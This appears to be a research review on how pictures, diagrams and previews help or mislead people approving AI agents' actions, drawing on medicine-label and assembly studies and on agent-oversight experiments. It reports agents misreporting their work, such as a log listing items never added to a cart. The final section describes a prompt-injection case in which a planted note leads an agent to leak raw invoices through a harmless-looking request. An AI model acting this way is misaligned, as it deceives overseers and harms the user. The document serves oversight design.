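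Knowledge of the subject also seems to help. Thai students in the health sciences, most of whom studied pharmacy, averaged 25.9 out of 30, compared with 20.9 in the social sciences and 20.2 in science and technology. In *Introducing the pictogram-based ocular motor and visual-perceptual symptom scale*, specialists matched an average of 9.7 out of 10 drawings of visual symptoms to their descriptions, and non-specialists matched 7.9. A programmer might likewise recognize a drawing of a server that the shop owner would mistake for a filing cabinet.

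### Redesign and explanation

Redesigning a pictograph can make it much easier to understand. Dowse and colleagues mostly tested new versions of pictographs that 40 isiXhosa speakers had seen in 2012. The score for constipation rose from 25% to 80%, and cough rose from 47.5% to 91.1%. But general body pain stayed at about 50%, and rash fell from 87.5% to 74.4%. The two groups had different levels of education, so the comparison is only suggestive. Van Beusekom's review found that repeatedly testing and redesigning pictographs with their intended users tends to make them easier to understand.

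Explaining a pictograph may sometimes be enough. *Transparency and translucency indices for 1,525 pictograms from the Aragonese Portal* distinguishes transparency (how easily people guess a meaning) from translucency (how closely the picture seems to fit a meaning they already know). Van Beusekom and colleagues discussed misread pictographs with 55 participants, and 34 said that at least one was clear once they knew what it meant. They might not remember the meaning later, though, and neither the Dutch nor the South African researchers retested people. Saramunee and colleagues describe an earlier study that did check long-term recall of nine pictographs. Four reached 67% at first and the researchers eventually validated seven, but the participants were pharmacy students.

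Explaining what a symbol means makes sense when the symbol recurs. Overseers could learn one symbol for "deletes files" and another for "spends money", but they would still need to know which files or how much money.

### Drawing the website update

The rsync command from the website example involves several of the things that are hard to draw. The table gives one possible drawing for each part of its meaning. The misreadings are guesses based on the medicine studies, not test results.

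| Meaning | Possible drawing | What a viewer might miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the new pages to the live website | A laptop, an arrow and a globe | Which pages, and which folder on the server |
| Delete the customers' photographs | A photograph with a slash through it | "This won't touch the photographs" |
| Delete everything that isn't on the laptop | Several files going into a bin | The rule that decides which files go |
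| The laptop has no copy of the photographs | A laptop with an empty picture frame | "The picture hasn't loaded" |
| An exclusion would keep the photographs | A photograph behind a padlock | "The photographs are already safe" |
| Do you want to allow this? | A question mark | "The agent needs help" |

The slash is the most dangerous of these drawings because it could cause what ANSI calls a critical confusion. Someone who knows it as a sign of prohibition could reasonably conclude that the agent isn't allowed to touch the photographs, and approve the command for that reason.

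A pair of drawings showing the server before and after the command would avoid the slash. The first would contain old pages and photographs, and the second only new pages. For the corrected command, the second drawing would also contain the photographs, so the two commands would look different. But the owner would have to read the drawings as a sequence and notice that something was missing. They might also think the agent was moving the photographs to an archive, or that one small photograph represented a decoration on the old pages instead of thousands of customers' pictures.

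## Instructions that combine text and pictures

A caption reading "This permanently deletes all the customers' photographs" would correct both misreadings of the before-and-after drawings, because it rules out archiving the photographs and deleting only a single decorative picture. The drawings might also help an owner who reads the caption but can't picture the result. Researchers have tested combinations of text and pictures in assembly instructions and medicine labels. Some studies found a large benefit, others found none, and in a few the pictures made understanding worse.

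### The loading-cart experiment

Stone and Glock (1980), in *How Do Young Adults Read Directions With and Without Pictures*, asked 90 students at Cornell University to assemble a small model of a loading cart from a children's construction kit. The parts fit together in many ways, and their shapes give little clue to the finished object. In a pilot study, ten students tried to build the model without directions, and none produced anything like a cart.

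Stone and Glock gave one group of students written directions, another group line drawings and a third group both. The text described 12 steps, and the drawings showed the assembled pieces at each stage. The researchers meant the two versions to contain the same information, so that students with both would learn nothing extra. All the students first learned to identify every part by name. The researchers then filmed them at work and counted their uncorrected errors.

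| Directions | Students | Average errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 31 | 2.54 | 2.23 |
| Drawings only | 29 | 3.34 | 2.17 |
| Text and drawings | 30 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Students given both text and drawings made far fewer errors than students given only one of the two. The difference between text alone and drawings alone was not statistically significant.

The drawings mainly prevented orientation errors, in which a student attached a part in the right place but facing the wrong way. Both groups with drawings made fewer of these errors than the text-only group. The text needed repeated reminders to check the direction of tabs and smooth sides, which a drawing shows at a glance. The groups didn't differ significantly in the other kinds of error, which were attaching a part in the wrong place, choosing the wrong part and leaving a part out.

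But drawings alone produced the highest average number of errors, so the text must have helped too. The two versions may have been less equivalent than Stone and Glock intended. The drawings had no arrows, so they showed the result of a step without the movement that produced it, while the text specified whether to insert, slide or screw.

Students who had both text and drawings typically looked at a new drawing for a second or two, then read the text, returning to the drawing as they read. On average they glanced at the drawings 36 times for 1.84 seconds each, or about 66 seconds in total, and spent 309 seconds on the text. Students with only drawings looked at them for 160 seconds, so the group with both spent more than twice as long studying the directions. The extra time may account for some of that group's accuracy.

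Stone and Glock randomly assigned the first 59 students to drawings with or without text, then recruited 31 more from the same pool to read text alone. A test of spatial ability found no significant difference between the three groups, but they could have differed in other ways. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence that adding text to drawings helps. Most approval requests already contain text, so the more relevant comparison is between text alone and text with drawings, which was not randomized.

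### Explicit how-to information

Schorr and Glock (1983), in *Comprehending Procedural Instructions*, used the same cart with 68 students. They again compared text, pictures and both, but also varied how explicit the directions were. For example, the explicit text used the verb "slide" for putting a rod through a clip, while the general text used "move". The explicit pictures showed a new part beside its destination, with an arrow, while the general pictures showed it already in place.

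Students with explicit directions left fewer errors, whichever form they used (p = 0.021). The paper's text reports a much stronger result, but that number nearly matches one from the analysis of assembly times and is probably a mistake. Explicit directions didn't make students faster or slower.

The large advantage of combining text and pictures did not reappear. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the three forms (p = 0.095). With about 23 students per form, Schorr and Glock could have missed a modest benefit but would probably have detected one as large as in the first experiment. Their students also had to think aloud, and half of the students given pictures saw more informative ones than Stone and Glock had used.

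The form did affect which errors students made. Students who had pictures, with or without text, made fewer orientation errors. Those with pictures alone were more likely to leave out parts or build something unsturdy, which supports the idea that words are better for the details of construction. They were also the least likely to attach parts in the wrong place, while students with both text and pictures made this error about as often as those with text alone. Schorr and Glock don't explain why, but some students may have followed the words when the picture would have helped more. Students with text alone also took longer than the other two groups.

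*Understanding Picture-Text Instructions* (Glock, Bieger and colleagues, 1984) summarizes further experiments from the same project. In one, 108 people received directions that contained or lacked three kinds of information: what action to take, where things go, and what the steps are part of. People whose directions lacked any of these worked more slowly and made more errors.

A follow-up experiment varied whether text or pictures conveyed each kind of information. People made fewer errors when the text described where things go, but worked much faster when pictures showed it. The error result conflicts with the earlier finding that drawings prevent orientation errors, so using pictures for space and words for action is too simple a rule. When pictures showed what the steps were part of, people worked faster and made slightly fewer errors. It made no difference whether text or pictures conveyed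 the action itself.

The Cornell results suggest checking whether the necessary information is there at all before choosing a form for it.

Glock and colleagues also mention preliminary work on directions that readers could expand by touching a word or an object on a computer screen. About two-thirds of people with paper directions made errors without noticing, while nobody using the expandable version left an error uncorrected. The summary gives too little detail about these studies to rule out other explanations, such as more practice or more time. Still, the expandable directions are an early precedent for approval requests that start with a short summary and let the overseer open the details.

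### Medicine labels with and without drawings

Someone building a cart can notice a mistake along the way, because a misplaced part may not fit the next one. An overseer is more like a patient reading a medicine label, who usually doesn't discover a misunderstanding until after taking the medicine, if at all.

Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005) interviewed 130 patients at three family clinics in Toronto for *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*. They showed each patient five labels of the kind pharmacies stick on pill bottles, first with text only and then with the same text beside a small drawing. Both times, they asked how the patient would take the medicine.

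All 130 patients understood the three simplest labels (take with water, take with food, and avoid alcohol) without drawings, so the drawings could not improve on the text. The other two labels each contained three pieces of information, and an answer counted as completely correct only if it included all three.

| Label | Completely correct, text only | Completely correct, text and drawing | Answers that improved | Answers that got worse |
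|---|---|---|---|---|
| May cause drowsiness; alcohol may add to it; take care when driving or using machinery | 44 (34%) | 44 (34%) | 6 | 11 |
| Take on an empty stomach, a set number of hours apart from meals | 71 (55%) | 72 (55%) | 9 | 9 |

Most of the patients whose answers got worse had described only the drawing. They said "drowsiness" or "empty stomach" and left out the rest of the label, although they had just read the same words without a drawing. Most of those who improved seemed to have paid attention to the text. The drawings were also poor substitutes for the message, because patients needed some knowledge of anatomy to recognize the outline of a stomach, and the outline didn't show how many hours to wait.

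The study design leaves some doubt about how much harm the drawings did, because every patient saw the plain labels first and none read them twice for comparison. Some patients may have given a shorter answer the second time because they had already answered the question. But a second reading should have helped some patients, which would make the drawings look better than they were. Nearly three-quarters of the patients read at a ninth-grade level or above, so the results provide little evidence about people with low literacy.

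Hwang and colleagues suggest replacing such drawings with a common symbol, such as a large exclamation mark, to emphasize the text. A reader can't mistake an exclamation mark for the whole message. But the symbol would probably be less effective if it appeared on every label.

A much larger survey in Lebanon had a more favorable result. In *Comprehension of prescription orders with and without pictograms*, Mourad, Younes and colleagues (2023) gave 1,848 people an online questionnaire about six instructions, such as taking a medicine every other day or storing it in the refrigerator. The average score was 9.36 without pictograms and 10.88 with them. Mourad and colleagues don't explain how six questions with one right answer each could produce averages above nine, so it is hard to tell what the 1.52-point difference means.

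The size of the sample doesn't make up for weaknesses in the design. People scored better in the second half of the survey, which had pictographs, but the first half could have prepared them for it, so the survey doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pictographs. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers recruited people through chains of contacts. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had a university degree, and their health literacy wasn't measured.

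### What the combined evidence shows

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. A common measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. I² is an estimate of how much of the variation between the experiments' results is due to real differences between them instead of chance. When I² is high, the average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one picture.

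*Do You Get the Picture?* combined 39 experiments, published between 1985 and 2018, on students' reading comprehension. Adding graphics to text raised comprehension by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average student with graphics ahead of about 65% of students without them. The benefit didn't depend on grade level, and it didn't differ significantly between pictures, pictorial diagrams and flow diagrams.

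The evidence on health information is also positive on average. *Using pictures to convey health information* (2020) covers 54 randomized trials and combines the results of 42. Pictures moderately improved understanding and recall overall, and greatly improved understanding among people with lower health literacy, but results varied substantially between trials, both overall and in this group. Icons with few words seemed the most promising format.

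There is less evidence for pictographs on medicine packaging. Ferreira-Alfaya, Zarzuelo-Romero and Cura (2024), in *Pharmaceutical pictograms to improve textual comprehension*, searched for randomized trials up to April 2023 and found only eight that measured comprehension. In most of these, participants understood more with pictographs, but the trials differed so much in their readers, text difficulty and the cultural familiarity of their pictographs that the reviewers couldn't confirm a general benefit.

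*The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care* (Galmarini, Marciano and Schulz, 2024) reviewed 28 studies of visual health materials. There was enough data to combine results only for videos.

| Comparison | Studies | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and any traditional method | 10 | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.75) | 69% |
| Video and written material | 5 | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.82) | 33% |
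| Video and a conversation with a doctor | 6 | 0.36 (−0.06 to 0.77) | 82% |

These numbers don't show that a still picture would improve an approval request, because the videos lasted 11 minutes on average and a video can add narration, movement and a fixed order of events. The review is also relevant because 18 of its 28 studies concerned informed consent, in which patients have to understand a procedure before they agree to it. Videos did not clearly outperform a conversation with a doctor. Galmarini and colleagues think this is because doctors can check what a patient has understood and rephrase their explanation. An overseer might benefit similarly from being able to ask the agent questions, if its answers were accurate.

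Averages can also hide groups of readers whom pictures don't help. In *Visual support in easy language*, González-Sordé, Soler-Vilageliu and colleagues (2025) tested 52 adults, half of whom had an intellectual disability. The participants read simplified texts with photographs, illustrations or no images, and the images had no effect on comprehension in either group. Eye tracking showed that the participants with an intellectual disability, whom the images were most supposed to help, explored them less than the other participants did and spent more time on the text and the blank parts of the page.

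Studies of adding symbols to text have had opposite results. González-Sordé and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which people with mild or borderline learning disabilities understood texts better with symbols. *Symbolated texts as an assistive technology* reports that people with intellectual and developmental disabilities did worse when symbols accompanied the text.

Advice to writers is stronger than this evidence justifies. In an earlier review, González-Sordé and a colleague found that all 23 guidelines for simplified writing mentioned visual support. Two British guidelines gave conflicting advice on whether to put images to the left or the right of the text. *Why ask them?* (Kooijmans, 2025) describes a similar problem with questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities. When Kooijmans began the research in 2018, most advice on adapting questionnaires came from practitioners'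 experience.

### Why pictures might help or hurt

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different results.

The psychologist Allan Paivio argued in 1971 that people process written words only verbally, but process images both visually and verbally. This dual coding gives people two routes to the same memory, so they can retrieve it through one if the other fails. Richard Mayer, who studies learning from multimedia, later built on the idea. In his theory, people have separate channels for what they see and what they hear, each with limited capacity, and they learn by selecting information, organizing it and connecting it to what they already know.

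If pictures help mainly by aiding memory, they should help most when people have to recall instructions later. That fits the improvement in recall across the health trials. Memory explains the first loading-cart experiment less well, because the students could look at the directions whenever they liked. An overseer can usually reread a request before deciding, so a memory aid may add little unless the decision depends on something no longer on the screen.

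Stone and Glock suggest that readers use each form to resolve ambiguity in the other. A student who doesn't understand "the side groove of the block" can look for the groove in the drawing, and one who can't tell from the drawing how a part attaches can read the word "slide". Pictures should then help only where they clarify something the text leaves unclear. This explains why pictures couldn't improve Hwang's simplest labels, which patients already understood, and why a drawing of drowsiness couldn't help anyone understand the advice about machinery.

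The 36 glances at the drawings fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the cameras recorded when students looked away from the text, not what they had just read. If students were resolving ambiguities, they should have turned to the drawings at the same difficult phrases. A more precise eye tracker could test that.

Two findings count against another possible explanation, that a combination helps because people can choose whichever of words or pictures they learn better from. Readers would then be expected to rely mostly on one form, but students in the loading-cart experiment kept switching between the two. Stone and Glock also cite an experiment that looked for effects of cognitive style and found nothing significant.

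A picture may also provide context for the text. According to the psychologist David Rumelhart's theory of reading, people form a guess about what a text describes and use it to interpret the details. Someone who has seen a drawing of a loading cart can make sense of "column" and "base" more easily than someone who has no idea what they are building. If so, pictures should help most when readers see them early and when the text is hard to follow without knowing its subject. Students in the first experiment usually looked at the drawing before reading.

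A wrong guess can lead to mistakes, however. Several of Schorr and Glock's students decided that they were building a toy car, and their models contained many errors. A picture could mislead an overseer in the same way. If the rsync request showed a laptop, an arrow and a globe above the arguments, the shop owner might take it for a simple upload and read "Delete unmatched files: yes" as a routine part of uploading.

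Finally, a picture can draw attention away from the text. Readers should then remember or report what the picture shows and miss what only the words explain. Most of the answers that got worse in Toronto fit this pattern. The effect should also be weaker when people hear the text, because they can look at the picture while they listen. In *When do pictures help learning from expository text?*, fourth graders learned more about biology with pictures, and did better when they heard the text than when they read it.

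Simplifying a picture can reduce the distraction. *Keep it simple* reports that streamlined illustrations improved beginning readers' attention and comprehension, and cites a few studies in which elementary school students read faster and more accurately without illustrations. Children learning to read have less attention to spare than most adults, so these results probably exaggerate the problem for an adult overseer. But some of the patients in Toronto stopped at the picture, even though they were mostly competent adult readers.

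Several of these processes can operate at once. A drawing may help one patient understand a label but lead another to ignore the words. A study that reports only average scores would then find no effect.

### When to add a picture

A picture is most likely to help when it clarifies something the words leave unclear. Suppose the rsync request says the command will delete everything else in the server's web folder. The owner may not know that the customers' photographs are in that folder. A drawing of the web folder with `uploads` inside it would show that the photographs are among the files to be deleted. Using the same words or color for the photographs in both the drawing and the text should make the connection easier to see. *Cross-Representational Signaling and Cohesion Support Inferential Comprehension of Text–Picture Documents* cites numerous studies in which such links improved comprehension.

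Pictures tend not to improve comprehension when readers already understand the text, or when the picture repeats the part they found easy. A laptop icon beside "Put the new pages online" would probably not affect comprehension, though it might make the request more pleasant to read. González-Sordé and colleagues describe research in which graphics often made online lessons more enjoyable without consistently improving understanding. A designer who asked overseers which screen they preferred could therefore easily choose one that isn't the easiest to understand.

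The risk of harm is greatest when a picture shows only part of the message but looks complete. If these findings apply to agents at all, an arrow from a laptop to a globe is a bad illustration for the rsync command, even beside a sentence that mentions the deletion. An owner who looks only at the arrow will think they are approving just an upload. If only one picture fits, it should show the loss of the photographs, because overlooking that would harm the owner most.

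## Diagrams, screenshots and generated images of an agent's work

Software has to make a new picture for each action an agent proposes, just as it has to write a new description. It can arrange the agent's steps in a flowchart, capture a screenshot, compare files before and after a change, or have a model generate an image of the expected result. Each would give a shop owner reviewing a website update different information about it.

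| Picture | What it shows | What the owner could learn | What the owner could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The order of the steps and where they branch | The agent will copy the new pages, then check the home page | That the copying step also deletes files |
| Screenshot | One screen at one moment | What the home page looks like | Everything that isn't on that screen, including `uploads` |
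| Before-and-after view | The difference between two states | Which files the server will gain and lose | Why the agent wants the change |
| Generated image | A model's prediction of a result | What the website might look like afterwards | Whether the prediction is right |

An accurate screenshot can still mislead the owner. If the agent ran the rsync command and then captured the home page, the screenshot would show exactly the website the owner had asked for, because the customers' photographs appear on other pages.

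### The website update as a file tree

A before-and-after view suits the rsync command best, because the danger lies in what disappears. It could take the form of a file tree, which lists the contents of a folder with subfolders indented:

```
BEFORE                          AFTER
/var/www/                       /var/www/
  index.html                      index.html     replaced
  prices.html                     prices.html    replaced
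                                  contact.html   added
  spring-sale.html                               DELETED
  uploads/                                       DELETED
    3,000 photographs                            (not in ./site/)
```

For the corrected command, the photographs would appear on both sides, as in the before-and-after drawings of the server. Ordinary software could build this tree from the server's file list and a trial run of rsync, grouping the photographs to keep the tree short. But grouping can hide a smaller loss. If the command deleted only 12 photographs, the label "`uploads/` changed" would be accurate but nearly useless, so the tree should show how many were deleted.

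### Finding mistakes in screenshots and flowcharts

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. They used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Its interface displays a trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasoning and results, as text and a series of screenshots.

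In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | An example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| Save all of a recipe website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
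| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it |

The person ordering pizza believed the log, although the browser showed otherwise. The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realized that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can claim a different price by ticking a box. Mistakes like this are hard to see in a screenshot because, even if it includes the empty box, it doesn't show that leaving the box empty was a decision.

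These numbers combine the person's failures with the agent's. They also can't show whether the screenshots helped, because there was no second display for comparison. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers next tried three ways of summarizing it.

Participants in the second study saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The first of three summaries was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a checklist of the answer's requirements, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests. All three came with highlighted screenshots, and participants could also see the full trace.

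| Summary | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when the answer was right | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This helps explain why the flowchart did worst. An agent that visits the right website but misreads the price produces the same flowchart as one that reads it correctly. The list of assumptions, by contrast, showed choices that might have changed the answer.

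The percentages are only a rough guide, because each summary had its own three tasks, and some may have been harder than others. People also spent the most time on the requirements and assumptions, and consulted the full trace most often when using them. Some complained that the checklist separated the answer from its context. The researchers concluded that people need to see both the outcome and the process, and to move easily between them.

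### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

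| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants accepted two more right answers with the new interface, but missed the same number of wrong answers with both. If the answers had been approval requests, participants would have approved 46% of the unsafe ones with either interface.

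The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g. When participants caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. The minus sign means participants took less time. The effect on overall accuracy was 0.18, just below the usual threshold for a small effect. The effect on participants' confidence when they missed an error was 0.85, which counts as large.

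With only 12 participants, all these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have made people faster. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

The interface's green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. Participants often checked the parts where mistakes would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many also repeated the task themselves in a browser, which they might not do in everyday life. This may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two displays.

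Readers can't scroll a screenshot or change a setting to see what happens. A link to the original page may not help, because the page can open without the filters the agent applied. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system that picks out the pages an agent relied on, reopens them live with the agent's settings in place, and highlights the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searches in nearby Highland Park. The user can spot the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

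Selecting pages this way removes a lot of clutter. In 96 tasks that the researchers analyzed, agents took about 12 steps on average, but only three contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly false starts, failed clicks and moving between pages.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with ordinary source links. They could read the agent's steps in both cases. For tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with links. Their confidence was also higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82 with links. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with links. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% with links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

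Making evidence easier to find doesn't necessarily make people question it. Some of HANSEL's users checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without examining whether it had taken them correctly. People made much the same mistake with the flowcharts.

All of these people were also checking existing answers and could look up the facts on a live website, whereas an overseer deciding whether to approve the rsync command has no result to inspect yet.

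### Diagrams of known failures

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports much better results with a diagram. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs, such as product management and design, each examined three failed runs of a programming agent. They had only the raw trace for one run, the trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice for another, and the output of Joshi's system for the remaining one. The system drew a diagram of the agent's steps, explained the failure in words and recommended fixes. The table shows how accurately participants identified the root cause of each failure.

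| Participants | Raw trace | Trace with chatbot explanation | Diagram, explanation and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Non-technical participants with the full system did better than developers with a chatbot's explanation. They also understood the failure faster, in 4.2 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 minutes for those developers and 12.8 minutes for non-technical participants with a raw trace.

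In interviews, 18 of the 20 participants praised the diagrams without being asked about them. But the experiment can't show how much the diagrams helped, because nobody saw one without the explanation and recommendations. The written explanation stated the root cause, so a participant could have ignored the diagram and still answered correctly. In both groups, a chatbot's explanation with no diagram produced more than half of the improvement over raw traces. To isolate the diagram's effect, Joshi would have had to give some participants the same explanation and recommendations without the diagram. Each participant also saw only one failure in each form, so differences between the failures add uncertainty.

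These results are consistent with the poor performance of the flowcharts. Joshi's participants knew that the agent had failed, and the diagram marked where. The people reading flowcharts had to find out whether anything was wrong, and faulty steps looked the same as sound ones. A diagram of the website update could mark the deletion in red, but only if software had already recognized it as a problem, in which case a sentence could point it out as well.

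Diagrams are also only as reliable as the record behind them. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries of their own work and wanted to see observable actions. The researchers built VibeTrace, which draws diagrams from recorded tool use, code changes and outcomes. In a controlled study, people understood the agents' work and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with ordinary logs. Diagrams may also make long records less tiring to read. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) said that following a model's reasoning took less mental effort in an interactive diagram than in raw text.

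### Instructing a robot with images

Images had a clearer advantage over text in an experiment where people gave the instructions. In *ImageInThat*, Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to tell a robot how to do four jobs in a simulated kitchen, such as sorting fruit and washing dishes. In one version, participants dragged objects around in a picture of the kitchen, and each change became a step in the plan. In the other, they typed the steps.

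| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 111 seconds | 364 seconds |
| Average errors per task | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Average missing steps per task | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that the robot would understand (1 to 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant, but people left out significantly fewer steps with images. The images showed where everything was. People who typed had to remember which plate was already in the sink and find words to distinguish it from the others. One participant compared this to playing chess blindfolded.

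Mahadevan and colleagues describe the comparison as the best case for images and the worst case for text, because it required people to type every small step. Someone speaking to a capable robot might just say "wash the dishes". More importantly for approval requests, the participants wrote the plan themselves, so they already knew what a picture of a plate dragged into the sink meant. An overseer has to work out what the agent means by the picture and judge whether the plan is a good idea.

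The method might be more useful once an overseer has found a problem. A shop owner who wants to keep the photographs but has never heard of `--exclude` could drag `uploads` back into the "after" side of the file tree, and the agent could work out the new command. The owner would still need to see what the new command does, because the agent might misread the change. In a small test of translating pictures into robot code, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in all ten attempts at the easiest task and in seven of ten at the hardest. In the three failed attempts, it added code to rearrange some spoons.

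### Whether models can draw plans correctly

The kitchen pictures were reliable because software moved the objects exactly where the person put them. An image model has to infer what to draw from the request. *PlanViz* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 such models on 360 requests for routes on maps, workflow diagrams, and web pages or app screens. Some requests were for a new picture, and others supplied a picture to edit. One of the editing requests supplied a settings screen and asked what would happen if the user changed the display language to Chinese.

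A language model scored each picture for correctness from 0 to 1, using reference pictures and lists of requirements that people had prepared. Its scores agreed closely with those of human judges. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 write code that drew the picture. The table compares this approach with the best image model for each type of request.

| Picture | New, image model | New, drawn by code | Edited, image model | Edited, drawn by code |
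|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route on a map | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Workflow diagram | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Web page or app screen | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Models can therefore draw a new diagram quite well from a description, but they are much worse at showing how a real screen would change. The second task matters most for a preview, and it is harder because the model has to predict the effect of an action and leave everything else unchanged. The image models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The scores for code exclude pictures that the software failed to draw, so they somewhat overstate how dependable that approach was.

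The wrong pictures often looked convincing. Seedream 4.5, one of the two best models at editing screens, scored 0.79 for visual quality on those requests but only 0.30 for correctness. So an overseer can't tell whether a preview is correct by how realistic it looks. A correct description doesn't guarantee a correct picture either. When Li and colleagues asked four models for a plan in words and then a picture of it, three wrote a sensible plan, but none turned it into a useful picture.

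Plans that combine words and pictures can also contradict themselves. *Enhance Multimodal Consistency and Coherence for Text-Image Plan Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GPT-4o plan for growing onions in water. The glass container in the first picture becomes a white planter in the second. The second step's text recommends indirect sunlight, but its picture shows direct sun. In the third picture, the onions are growing in soil instead of water.

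Their solution builds the plan one step at a time. A language model drafts the text of a step, and an image model edits the previous picture to match, which helps keep the same container from one picture to the next. Another model then lists the objects, tools, action and goal it finds in the new picture, and the language model uses the list to revise the text. Three of the researchers compared these plans with GPT-4o's ordinary plans on 50 tasks and found that the pictures followed on from each other and matched the text much better. The method still struggled with delicate actions, such as those in craft projects, and with abstract ones that are hard to picture.

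Words and pictures can agree and still be inaccurate, however. Adjusting a recipe's text to fit its picture does little harm, but in an approval request both have to match the tool call, which determines what will happen. If an image model drew the server with its photographs intact and a language model then revised the description to agree, the owner would see a matching picture and description of an outcome that the tool call wouldn't produce.

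### Previews of what an agent will do

People seem to want previews of actions they can't undo. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students who tried a general-purpose agent were unhappy that it sent an email without showing it to them first. The paper recommends a visual preview and an explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people. It also notes that previewing every step may not be feasible, because later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones.

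An approval screen can simply display an email, because the finished message exists before the agent sends it. For most other actions, the system has to predict the result. Researchers have built "world models" that predict the next screen for agents operating phones and websites. According to *MobileDreamer* (2026), text predictions lose information about where things are on the screen, while full-image predictions take a lot of computing power and often get fine details wrong. These errors matter in an approval request, where one wrong digit can change the price or the recipient. So far, mostly software uses these predictions. Agents use them to choose better actions, and *SeerGuard* (2026) uses them to check automatically whether a phone agent's actions are safe.

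*Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated previews with people who were carrying out the steps themselves. The system used images, video and short explanations to show what an action would lead to and what could happen if the user did it differently. Twenty-four people tried it or one of two simpler guides while painting on a computer, playing a game or mixing cocktails. In the painting task, people with the full system completed more steps without a recorded error than people with basic guidance, and scored higher on a later quiz than people with basic guidance plus generated video. These comparisons were exploratory, and the other two tasks showed no such benefits.

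Interviews revealed two problems that an approval screen could also have. Some people overlooked the previews, even though they valued the explanations when they noticed them. Others matched the picture in front of them without understanding what it meant for later steps. Sun and colleagues give the example of a digital landscape in which a sun painted on its own layer looks the same as one painted on the background, but only the separate one can be moved later without damaging the sky.

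A preview of the shop's home page would have the same limitation, because it would look identical whether or not the command deleted the photographs. A preview of the photo gallery would show the loss, but the software would have to detect that the gallery was at risk to choose that page.

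## Showing how earlier steps bear on the action awaiting approval

An overseer can understand the next action and still approve something the user forbade, because the problem may lie in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. "Send report.csv to the auditor" describes the tool call accurately but gives the overseer no reason to refuse.

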